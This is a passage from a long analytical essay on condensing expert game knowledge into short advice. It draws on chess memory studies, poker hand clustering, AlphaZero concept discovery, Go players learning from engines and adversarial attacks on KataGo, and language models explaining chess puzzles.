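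The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 patterns was far too high an estimate. He argued that one stored pattern could serve for both White and Black, which would halve the number, and might also serve in different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Reflecting the board from left to right lowered the masters' recall from 77% to 63%, and weaker players also remembered less. A program that stored every pattern with its exact location lost 11 percentage points on average, close to the human players' average loss of 10. Gobet and Simon concluded that players store patterns together with their locations.

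Their evidence against the halving is weaker. Swapping the two sides' positions did not reliably change the players' recall. The program, which stored the two colours separately, lost only two points, so the players' result fits either view.

One piece of advice can cover many stored copies of the same pattern, so the number of copies hardly matters to someone writing advice. "Keep the pawns in front of your castled king" applies to White and Black on both sides of the board. Gobet and Simon also point out that many different patterns may call for the same general response, such as an attack on the king, so 50,000 patterns need not require 50,000 pieces of advice.

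### Patterns with blanks

Chase and Simon thought that chunks contained at most six or seven pieces. Later experiments on a computer screen found much larger ones, partly because players no longer had to pause to pick up more pieces by hand. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon revised the theory by adding *templates*, which are large chunks with slots for details that vary. For example, their program, CHREST, learned a template with a fixed core of 13 pieces and slots for details such as the squares of a white rook and a black knight. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds.

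They built three versions of the program, each sized to recall roughly as much as one group of players after five seconds. The percentages below come from the curves they fitted to the results. "Experts" here means players ranked between Class A and master.

| Players | Players' recall | Patterns in the program | Program's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 34% | 500 | 35% |
| Experts | 51% | 10,000 | 56% |
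| Masters | 95% | 300,000 | 86% |

The largest version has six times as many patterns as the usual estimate for masters, yet its recall is still worse than theirs. Estimates of how many patterns a master needs therefore depend heavily on the program used, and also on how it organises the patterns. When Gobet and Simon switched off the slots in the largest version, its recall stayed at about 64% for all viewing times between two and ten seconds.

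### Remembering a position and finding a move

Holding also objected that playing chess requires choosing moves, which is a different task from remembering positions. In a 1982 experiment, he and Robert Reynolds showed players random positions. Stronger players remembered no more of them than weaker players did, but they were better at finding the best move. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that chess skill is mainly a store of familiar patterns.

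Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board. A strange position may lead to a familiar one after a move or two, so a memory test on the first position misses much of what the player recognises. In their view, players use recognition to choose which moves to examine, then search through those moves. They cite masters' ability to play respectable speed chess with little time to search, and a study in which players tended to choose a familiar solution even when an unfamiliar one would have given checkmate sooner.

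The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter cannot see which positions a player is imagining. It also suggests that advice could still help, since a reader who can already calculate a few moves ahead may need to know only which moves to examine or which kind of position to aim for.

What experts can recall is a poor guide to how much a teacher must convey. It may overstate the amount, because rebuilding a position requires knowing the square of every piece, whereas choosing a move may require only noticing that a king has no escape. It may also understate the amount, because a player with perfect recall might still not know what to play. At eight seconds each, a learner could store 50,000 new chunks in about 111 hours, yet it takes nearly a decade to reach professional strength. Much of that time presumably goes into learning what the patterns mean.

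### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus went further and argued that beginners follow explicit rules but experts respond intuitively to whole situations. On this view, an expert pressed for rules can offer only beginners' rules, which do not produce expert performance.

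Gobet and Simon describe experiments consistent with this, in which chess players did a second task while recalling positions or solving problems. Performance suffered if the second task occupied visual and spatial memory, but not if it occupied only inner speech. Masters do not seem to talk themselves through a position, though someone else might still be able to describe what they are doing.

Shapiro's endgame rules show that a complete written account can exist even when masters think it impossible. CHREST's patterns are also explicit and could be printed out, but they are hard to teach because there are so many. However, CHREST imitates a master's recall and does not choose moves, so it may leave out the part of the skill that Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers had in mind.

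Their claim would also hold if complete rules existed but only experienced players could use them. To test the claim, a researcher could take a skill that experts say they cannot explain, give only some novices a written account of it, and have all of them play from new positions. If the readers closed most of the gap with the experts, the claim would be false for that game. Finding no improvement would be much weaker evidence, because a better text might still have succeeded.

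### Grouping poker hands

Poker programmers also face more situations than they can treat separately. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3.2 × 10^14 situations that a player can tell apart. Programmers usually group similar situations into *situation clusters* and treat all the situations in a cluster the same way. This looks promising as a form of advice, because a player would have to learn only the clusters and what to do in each.

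*Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) shows why it matters how a poker program groups hands. A pair of fours wins 57.0% of the time against a random hand, and a jack and ten of spades wins 57.5%, so grouping hands by their average chance of winning would put these two together. But the pair's chance of winning usually stays close to that average as the shared cards are dealt, while the jack and ten usually become either strong or weak. A pair of sixes and a king and queen of spades, which both win about 63% of the time, differ in the same way.

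Johanson and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of winning chances. They measure the distance between two hands by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one hand's distribution into the other's. The two pairs are 3.1 apart, and the fours are 6.2 from the jack and ten. A standard algorithm then forms the clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each hand to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its hands, and repeats the last two steps.

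Next, the program computes a policy for the clusters by playing against itself. After each round of play, it calculates how much better each alternative action would have done, then uses the better alternatives more often. All hands in a cluster share the same probabilities of betting, calling and folding.

Johanson and colleagues kept the 169 kinds of starting hand separate and used 9,000 clusters in each later round, which reduced the game to 57 million situations. When they grouped hands mainly by average winning chances, the best policy the clusters allowed would lose 94.8 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand to the best possible counter-strategy. Grouping by the distribution of those chances, and in the last round by the chances against eight types of opposing hand, reduced the loss to 64.8. A very weak player who folds every hand loses 750, and the two groupings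 eliminate 87% and 91% of that loss.

A good grouping does not guarantee a good policy. With the better grouping, the usual self-play method produced a policy with an exploitability of 282.4, which closed only 62% of the gap. Similarly, a reader given the right categories could do badly if the advice for each category was wrong.

### What more clusters add

*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) measured exploitability for different numbers of hand clusters in two no-limit hold'em situations with one shared card still to come. It compared grouping hands by average winning chances with grouping them by features that a language model suggests, such as how likely a hand is to improve. The model scores every hand on each feature, and an algorithm groups the hands by their scores. The table gives exploitability as a percentage of the pot.

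| Clusters | Situation 1, average chances | Situation 1, named features | Situation 2, average chances | Situation 2, named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.35 | 4.37 | 10.88 | 13.59 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 1.42 | 5.92 | 4.83 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 1.02 |

With only 20 clusters, the simpler description did better. The additional features helped only when there were enough clusters. How the clusters are chosen can also matter more than how many there are. In the first situation, 50 random clusters had an exploitability of 13.1%, about four times that of 20 clusters based on average chances. Fifty clusters based on both the average and how much it could vary had an exploitability of only 0.5%.

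The results for 100 clusters are less impressive as compression. The language model scored roughly 200 to 300 hands (about ten batches of 20 to 30), so each cluster contained only two or three hands on average.

More detail can make a policy worse. In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) studied a small poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. They computed a policy for a version in which neither player could tell jacks from queens, and the first player's exploitability in the real game was 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. It rose to 349 when they gave the first player full information but not the opponent. The more detailed policy was tailored to an opponent who could not tell a jack from a queen, which made it more exploitable by one who could.

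Waugh and colleagues proved that dividing the player's own hands more finely never increases exploitability if the opponent has full information while the program computes the policy. By analogy, longer advice may make a player more exploitable if its writer worked out the extra detail against unrealistically simple opponents.

### Why clusters resist description

Some clusters are much easier to describe than others. Johanson and colleagues divided the 169 starting hands into eight groups to represent the opponent's possible cards. The strongest group is "a pair of eights or higher". The next consists of a pair of sixes or sevens; an ace with any card from nine to king, or with a seven or eight of the same suit; a king with a ten, jack or queen, or with a nine of the same suit; or a queen with a jack or ten of the same suit. That description takes more than fifty words and covers one of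 only eight groups, all for the stage before any shared cards appear.

The algorithm assigns a hand to whichever centre is nearest, so the boundary of one cluster depends on where the others are. The boundaries need not match distinctions that players have names for, and they can shift if the program runs again or uses a different number of clusters. Naming every cluster would still not complete the advice, because the right action also depends on the bets so far. In the last round of the game that Johanson and colleagues used, a strategy needs a response to each of 5,670 betting sequences for each of the 9,000 clusters.

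Grouping poker hands by the words people use for them does not solve the problem. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) groups hands in a simplified poker game by numerical representations of their names. This method did better than random grouping but worse than grouping designed for poker. Li and Huang had a language model describe each hand and grouped the hands by the similarity of their descriptions. With 50 groups, exploitability was more than twice as high as with named features.

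The features are much easier to put into words than the clusters. Li and Huang's language model defined one feature as how close a hand is to the strongest possible on the current board, and gave examples of low, medium and high scores. The model also found useful features for a new betting game that Li and Huang had invented, in which some rovers travel well everywhere and others excel on only one type of terrain. Given only the rules, it suggested features that, with 30 clusters, reduced exploitability by 34% compared with grouping by average distance.

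The short list of things to look for may therefore be the most useful part of such a program for a human reader. For example, "Consider how often your hand will improve as well as how strong it is now" is sensible advice, even though it leaves out the boundaries and probabilities that make the program's policy precise.

### The size of a network

Programs can also do without clusters. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes a poker program in which a neural network learns from samples of play. Its policy was about as exploitable as one based on 3.6 million clusters. The network learned to treat similar situations alike without being given clusters, so the number of clusters in the older program is a poor measure of how much information the policy requires.

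The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, likewise gives only an upper limit on the information needed to describe the network's policy. A network with 100 million parameters of eight bits each takes 800 million bits to write down, so describing its policy takes at most that many bits, plus the instructions for running the network. If the network plays just as well with four bits per parameter, this limit falls by half, although the policy is no simpler.

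In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a large network that played blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. A fixed set of numbers can therefore hold a very strong chess policy, and the size of that set is an upper bound on the policy's description length. A smaller network or a concise set of rules that played equally well would lower the bound. Training a network of any size cannot rule out a shorter description.

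### The first patterns and the last

The first part of a large store of knowledge can still provide most of its benefit. In the simulations of chess memory, increasing the number of patterns from 500 to 10,000 raised recall by 21 percentage points, or about 2.2 points per thousand patterns added. Increasing it from 10,000 to 300,000 raised recall by 29 points, or 0.1 per thousand. The relationship was similar in Gobet and Simon's 1996 program, where each tenfold increase in patterns added roughly the same amount to recall. Playing strength need not follow the same curve.

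In its 2007 match against poker professionals, Polaris grouped similar situations into as many as about 300 million clusters. A year later, Hawrilenko's single threshold came closer than Polaris to the form of the eventual solution for the opening decision, though later rounds may well need far more than one threshold.

Suppose that a master knows 50,000 patterns, and that the second most useful is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first ten patterns then provide 26% of the total benefit, the first hundred 46% and the first thousand 66%. If all 50,000 were equally useful, the first ten would provide only 0.02%. We therefore cannot work out how much a short message could teach just by knowing how many patterns a master has.

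## Learning from superhuman engines: AlphaZero's chess concepts and Go

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess far better than any person, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its patterns therefore have no names, unlike many of a chess master's. If some of its skill consists of general ideas that chess players lack, someone might be able to find those ideas and teach them in a short lesson.

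Players already consult engines constantly, but usually about one position at a time. The answers are situational advice, and players have to work out for themselves what they have in common.

### Looking for known ideas in a network

A chess network turns a position into a long list of numbers at each layer, and its last layers give a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Researchers use *probing* to check whether a layer represents a human concept, such as control of the centre. They collect positions where the concept's value is known and look for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts this value from the layer's numbers. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that such formulas could accurately recover many human concepts from the trained network. Many of these concepts became recoverable at about the stage of training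 when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was growing fastest.

Human ideas may be harder to find in the layers that contribute most to a network's strength. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as centre control with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. Guessing would achieve 50% if half the positions contained the idea. The deeper layers may use other ideas instead, or they may still encode the human ideas in a form that the probes could not read.

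Probing can only find ideas that already have a name. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the program's choices.

### From a line of play to a concept vector

They first picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so these disagreements should involve things AlphaZero learned late in its training.

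Before moving, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. The tree contains the line of play it finally prefers and many lines it examined and rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that an idea lies behind the preference, and that the idea corresponds to a *concept vector*, a direction in the network's internal activity. Let z⁺(t) be the numbers in one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the numbers after t moves of a rejected line. The concept vector v is a list of weights that satisfies

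v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to the end of the line.

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Among the vectors that meet these conditions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to set most weights to zero, which removes whatever the idea does not need. A vector of zeros would also meet the conditions, so a working version needs the preferred line to score higher by some positive margin.

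Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After one move they are (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 2, 2) in the rejected one, and after two moves they are (4, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3). With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is (½, 0, 0), which puts the preferred line ahead by 1.5 after the first move and by 1 after the second. The first number alone separates the two lines, so the concept is whatever that number represents. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each.

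The problem is convex, which here means that any mixture of two acceptable vectors is also acceptable. A standard algorithm can therefore find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than those close to it. One pair of lines still leaves many acceptable vectors, so the method adds rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. It reverses the inequality for plans that prevent something, and it skips pairs of lines with nearly equal evaluations because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

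Once the researchers have a vector, they look for other positions in which it separates the preferred line from a rejected one at every step. These *prototypes* serve as chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

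### Sorting the vectors

A vector found this way may apply only to the position it came from. Schut and colleagues therefore tested each one on a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose the latest version whose top-ranked move matched the final version's on less than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained the student towards the final version's move probabilities on some of a concept's prototypes, then tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

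With the surviving concepts, a few dozen passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play would have. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably not specific to the concept. The student also has the same design as its teacher, unlike a grandmaster, and the theory of teaching predicts that a lesson that suits one learner may not suit another.

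The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran games by AlphaZero and games by grandmasters through the network and extracted the main directions of variation in each set. They then approximated each concept vector using a limited number of directions from each set, and kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the grandmasters' for every number of directions they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

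Novelty here is relative to how one network represents chess. In one of the two layers, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' games spanned 7,857, about 5% fewer. This suggests that people could learn something from AlphaZero's play, but it doesn't show that no player has ever had a particular idea. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to old ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a lasting advantage.

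### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each was tested on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

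| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. (This player's published gain is six percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than the printed 7 of 15.) If AlphaZero's own choices count as a perfect score, the lesson closed 29% of the gap.

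The pooled gain is 22 percentage points. If every puzzle were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4 to 40 points, so pure luck would be an unlikely explanation, but the size of the gain would be very uncertain. However, puzzles on the same concept are not independent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, about one in 18 studies would have at least eight rises among ten changes.

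Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles cannot give a standard error much below 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, which is respectable for a pilot study but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

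There was also no control group. Randomly dividing the puzzles between the two rounds prevents a systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per round, one round can easily be harder than the other. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for unnatural moves, rather than the concepts, after seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely.

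One control would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts. If they improved just as much, the vectors would have contributed nothing specific. That would be disappointing for the method but encouraging for people who write advice, since the grandmasters may have learned a general lesson that fits in a short phrase, such as "distrust the natural move".

The actual lesson was short as well. A position with 25 pieces takes about 240 bits, at just under ten bits per piece, and a line of ten moves adds about 50, so four puzzles with solutions take roughly 1,200 bits. That is slightly less than the 34-word rule about forks in tic-tac-toe. But the people who studied the puzzles were among the best chess players in the world, and a club player might gain nothing from them.

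### Learning an idea without a name

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. For White's ninth move in the first example, the grandmaster played a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and supports the centre, as primers recommend. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

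In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare for pushing a pawn from in front of White's own king. The push gives up the pawn to gain space and open lines. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and after seeing it, called the queen move useful but the pawn push "not natural".

It is hard to say what the two examples share. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. A club player could agree with this description and still not know what to play. Schut and colleagues also found links between the concept's vector and the known concepts of space and recapturing pieces, which narrow down the subject but don't supply a rule. Their method produces no written description, and they note that any description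 would have to use words for existing ideas.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a concept that did not transfer, which is preferring space (room for one's pieces) to material (the pieces themselves). This is much easier to put into words. "Space can be worth more than a piece" is clear, and many strong players would already accept it. But it leaves out AlphaZero's judgement of how much space is worth how much material in a given position, which those players lack.

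So the concept that was easy to name did not transfer, while the one that was hard to name did, at least in part. With four puzzles before and four after, this difference could easily be due to chance. It still shows that people may be unable to use an idea even when it has a good label, and that examples can sometimes teach an idea nobody has put into words. The study did not include written explanations, so whether a text could have taught either concept remains open.

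### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data on what people learn from a superhuman player. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, the best human player would score at most about one point in 1,600 games against it, so humans clearly had plenty to learn.

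Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, measured how much Korean professionals did learn. For each of 1.3 million moves played between January 2014 and March 2020, they had an engine choose its own move in the same position. They then calculated

Δ = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the engine's move would leave the player with a 54% chance and the move actually played leaves 51%, Δ is three percentage points. The average loss was 3.5 points per move and the median 1.7, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the total.

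For a year and a half after the match with Lee Sedol, professionals could study AlphaGo's moves but could not use it to test other moves. From October 2017 they could use open-source engines such as Leela Zero, which show the expected replies to any move the player wants to try and the estimated chance of winning after each. Shin and colleagues found that the players' moves improved in the second period, and that seeing AlphaGo's moves alone seems to have brought no meaningful gain.

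They conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning as well as its actions. The comparison does not quite isolate reasoning, because an engine at home also provides as many examples as the player has time for. Access to an engine does seem to matter. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who could not use the engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The same paper cites a study in which move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of an engine's release, and the gain levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

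The professionals' moves also became more novel. *Computers and chess masters* cites later work by Shin and others in which greater novelty went together with better decisions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have also matched the choices of an AlphaGo Zero-style program much more often since 2017. These findings are compatible because a move copied from an engine can still be new compared with earlier human games, as when a player abandons an old opening for the one an engine rates highest.

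Players can copy some of this without understanding it. Every game starts from an empty board, so they can memorise an unusual early move and play it again. Later moves are harder to reuse because the exact position will practically never recur. In the second game against Lee Sedol, for example, AlphaGo's now famous 37th move had, by its own estimate, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen by a human. To benefit from that move, a player has to understand its purpose. This may be why professionals learned so little from the early games, although the aggregate figures cannot confirm it.

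None of this is advice in the strict sense, since a player with an engine at home can consult it without limit. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. In Go, this required engines that players could consult everyday, and the studies measured the moves, not any principles the players may have drawn from them.

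### A short plan for beating an engine

One machine discovery in Go does fit into a few sentences, and it is a way to beat the engines themselves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available engine at the time. The program, called an adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts that its opponent will play as it does, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

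Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After blocking this trick, they repeated the training and produced an adversary with a different plan, which can be stated in 39 words: "Build a small group, let the engine surround it with a ring of connected stones, quietly surround the ring, and close in before the engine defends. Hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win."

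KataGo badly misjudges these rings. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before it loses the stones. More search helps but doesn't fix the problem. In five positions from lost games, Wang and colleagues let KataGo use a billion search steps on a single move, and it chose a losing move each time.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the plan without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine extra stones would be practically certain to beat anyone. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had so many holes that the bot could easily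 have saved its stones, but it didn't.

| Player following the plan | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pelrine | KataGo bot on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| Adversary | KataGo, 4,096 search steps per move | Won 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Adversary | KataGo, 10 million search steps per move | Won 72% of 50 |
| Adversary | Leela Zero | Won 8 of 132 |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo | Won 5 of 142 |

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its win rate fell to 6% against Leela Zero and below 4% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search steps per move, and other people have since used the method against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The number of human games is small, but people seem to have applied the idea to other engines more successfully than the program that found it. A player who understands the aim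 can adapt when the opponent replies unexpectedly, whereas the adversary kept predicting KataGo's replies whichever engine it was playing.

It is less clear how much the 39 words would help on their own. Pelrine learned from complete game records, and he already knew how to surround a group, hold territory elsewhere and judge when a capture had become inevitable. In his game against KataGo with 100,000 search steps, the inner group was in place by move 36 and the ring was surrounded by move 122. KataGo didn't resign until move 210, so a beginner who had only read the plan would have had many chances to go wrong.

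The plan was much harder to find than to state. Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Go players had worked with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting this weakness.

### Repairing the engines

After the plan became public, KataGo's developers trained the engine against it. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which one player was already building the trap. By May 2023, the original adversary was nearly harmless and lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing its total training by about half, and it won 47% of 400 games against the updated network at 4,096 search steps per move. It still captured a ring, but in a slightly different way.

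*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another retrained adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network. The developer also added positions from this attack to the training, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The newer rings were larger and had different shapes inside, but a human defender would have had no trouble with any of them.

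The repairs made the attack harder, as later adversaries won less often and each needed more training. The engines seem to have learned to avoid particular versions of the trap rather than the general danger, so the short description remained accurate after exact copies of the first attack stopped working. Neither study measured how often a person who knew only the general plan would beat the repaired networks.

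### What the plan is worth against other opponents

Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games correspond to a rating about 460 points above the bot's. If that rating held against every opponent, he would be by far the strongest Go player in history. The adversary would rank higher still, yet it loses to most amateurs, who notice that their own stones are in danger. Because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats those amateurs, no single list of ratings can describe all three.

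The results give a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly for a game as large as Go. If the two sides start with equal chances, perfect play would average at least 0.5 points per game. KataGo averaged less than 0.03 against the adversary, so its exploitability was at least 0.47 points per game out of a possible 0.5. An engine can therefore be superhuman against nearly every opponent and still be almost maximally exploitable.

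For the same reason, how much the plan helps depends almost entirely on the opponent. Against the unrepaired KataGo, it raised a player's chance of winning from almost none to 93%. Against people it probably does harm, because a small group deep in enemy territory and a loose net around the attackers are a poor use of moves if the opponent defends in time.

Suppose following the plan raises a player's score from 0 to 0.93 against a vulnerable engine but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 against an equally strong human. The second pair of figures is a guess, because nobody has tested strong players who follow the plan stubbornly against people. On these assumptions, the plan raises the player's average score only if such engines make up more than 30% of opponents. Adding seven words, "Use this only against engines like KataGo", would remove the loss if the reader knows who the opponent is.

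## Describing the plan for one position: chess puzzles and Diplomacy

The plan for beating KataGo is useful in many games, whereas the moves a chess engine recommends usually apply to one position. Cui and colleagues, who supplied the five-step list for tic-tac-toe, asked whether a language model could turn those moves into prose that helps a weaker player. They judged each text by how well its readers then played, so we can calculate directly from their results how much of the gap each text closed.

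### From a tree of moves to a paragraph

The study uses chess puzzles, which are positions where a short sequence of good moves gains a clear advantage. The reader makes the first and last moves, and the opponent replies in between. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a complete plan for a puzzle where the reader makes three moves must cover 1 + 35 + 35² = 1,261 positions. Cui and colleagues kept only the three opponent replies that the engine Stockfish ranks highest at each turn. That leaves 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 positions, each with the engine's best move.

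They gave this pruned tree to a language model and asked for a short description that another player could follow. In some versions, the model criticised and rewrote its description up to three times. In others, it received keywords for the puzzle's main ideas, such as "fork" or "king safety", instead of the tree. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2025) had already used chess concepts to guide a model's commentary on moves. Human judges found that commentary accurate, informative and fluent, but a fluent comment doesn't necessarily tell the reader what to play.

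To score a reader, Stockfish evaluates the position at the end of the puzzle. If the reader is ahead by c hundredths of a pawn, the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

A level position scores 0.5, an extra pawn 0.59 and an extra rook about 0.86.

After the reader's first move, the engine tries its three best replies, not just the one in the main line (the best moves for both sides), and the reader answers each one. Play continues only from the answer that leaves the reader worst off, and the procedure repeats until the puzzle ends. This substitute for exploitability takes less computation, because measuring exploitability itself would require testing every reply. It is also more demanding than playing the main line alone. In a puzzle with two moves by the reader, someone who finds the right move 90% of the time gets through the main line without a mistake 81% of the time, but through all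 three replies only 66% of the time.

### What two language models gained

Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, wrote and read the descriptions in the main experiment. The table gives their average scores as readers on 100 puzzles, with the gap closed shown in brackets.

| What the reader received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Keywords | 0.611 (−4%) | 0.320 (18%) |
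| The pruned tree itself | 0.851 (90%) | 0.602 (60%) |
| o3's text, written from keywords | 0.648 (10%) | 0.475 (41%) |
| o3's text, written from the tree | 0.813 (75%) | 0.580 (56%) |
| The same text after revision | 0.851 (90%) | 0.654 (67%) |
| gpt-oss-120b's text, written from the tree | 0.795 (68%) | 0.619 (62%) |
| The same text after revision | 0.678 (22%) | 0.525 (48%) |
| Best possible play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

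The best prose was as useful to o3 as the tree, and slightly more useful to gpt-oss-120b. Some of o3's gain may come from thinking about the position again rather than from the advice. When o3 had no description but could criticise and change its own moves, its score rose to 0.698, which closes 30% of the gap. gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower when it could do the same.

The tree is essentially an answer key, because it lists the engine's move against as many top replies as the test uses. A reader who looked up every move would score close to 0.877, but gpt-oss-120b closed only 60% of the gap when given the tree. Since the tree contained all the information needed, the remaining gap must come from how the model read it. Cui and colleagues found the same problem when o3 played xiangqi (Chinese chess), a game it has less knowledge of. On 50 positions with an optimum of 0.651, the tree raised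 o3's score from 0.083 to 0.453 (65% of the gap), and prose raised it to 0.388 (54%). They suspect that o3 treats the tree as a hint and still relies on its own judgement.

Keywords alone helped little, because knowing that a position involves a certain idea doesn't tell a player which piece to move. In one puzzle, Black's only legal capture is to take a rook with the king, but the descriptions that o3 and gpt-oss-120b wrote from the keywords both recommended capturing with the queen. The large gain for gpt-oss-120b from o3's keyword-based text is only a partial exception, because o3 had added specific moves from its own knowledge of chess. Giving o3 the keywords as well as the tree didn't help either. It tended to add the concepts to the description instead of using them to shorten it.

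Revision helped only when the writer could recognise its own mistakes. In the same puzzle, gpt-oss-120b had access to the engine's tree throughout, and its original text correctly told Black to take the rook and expect a favourable endgame. After three rounds of criticism, it still recommended the capture but invented a series of checks and concluded that Black was losing.

### What the descriptions leave out

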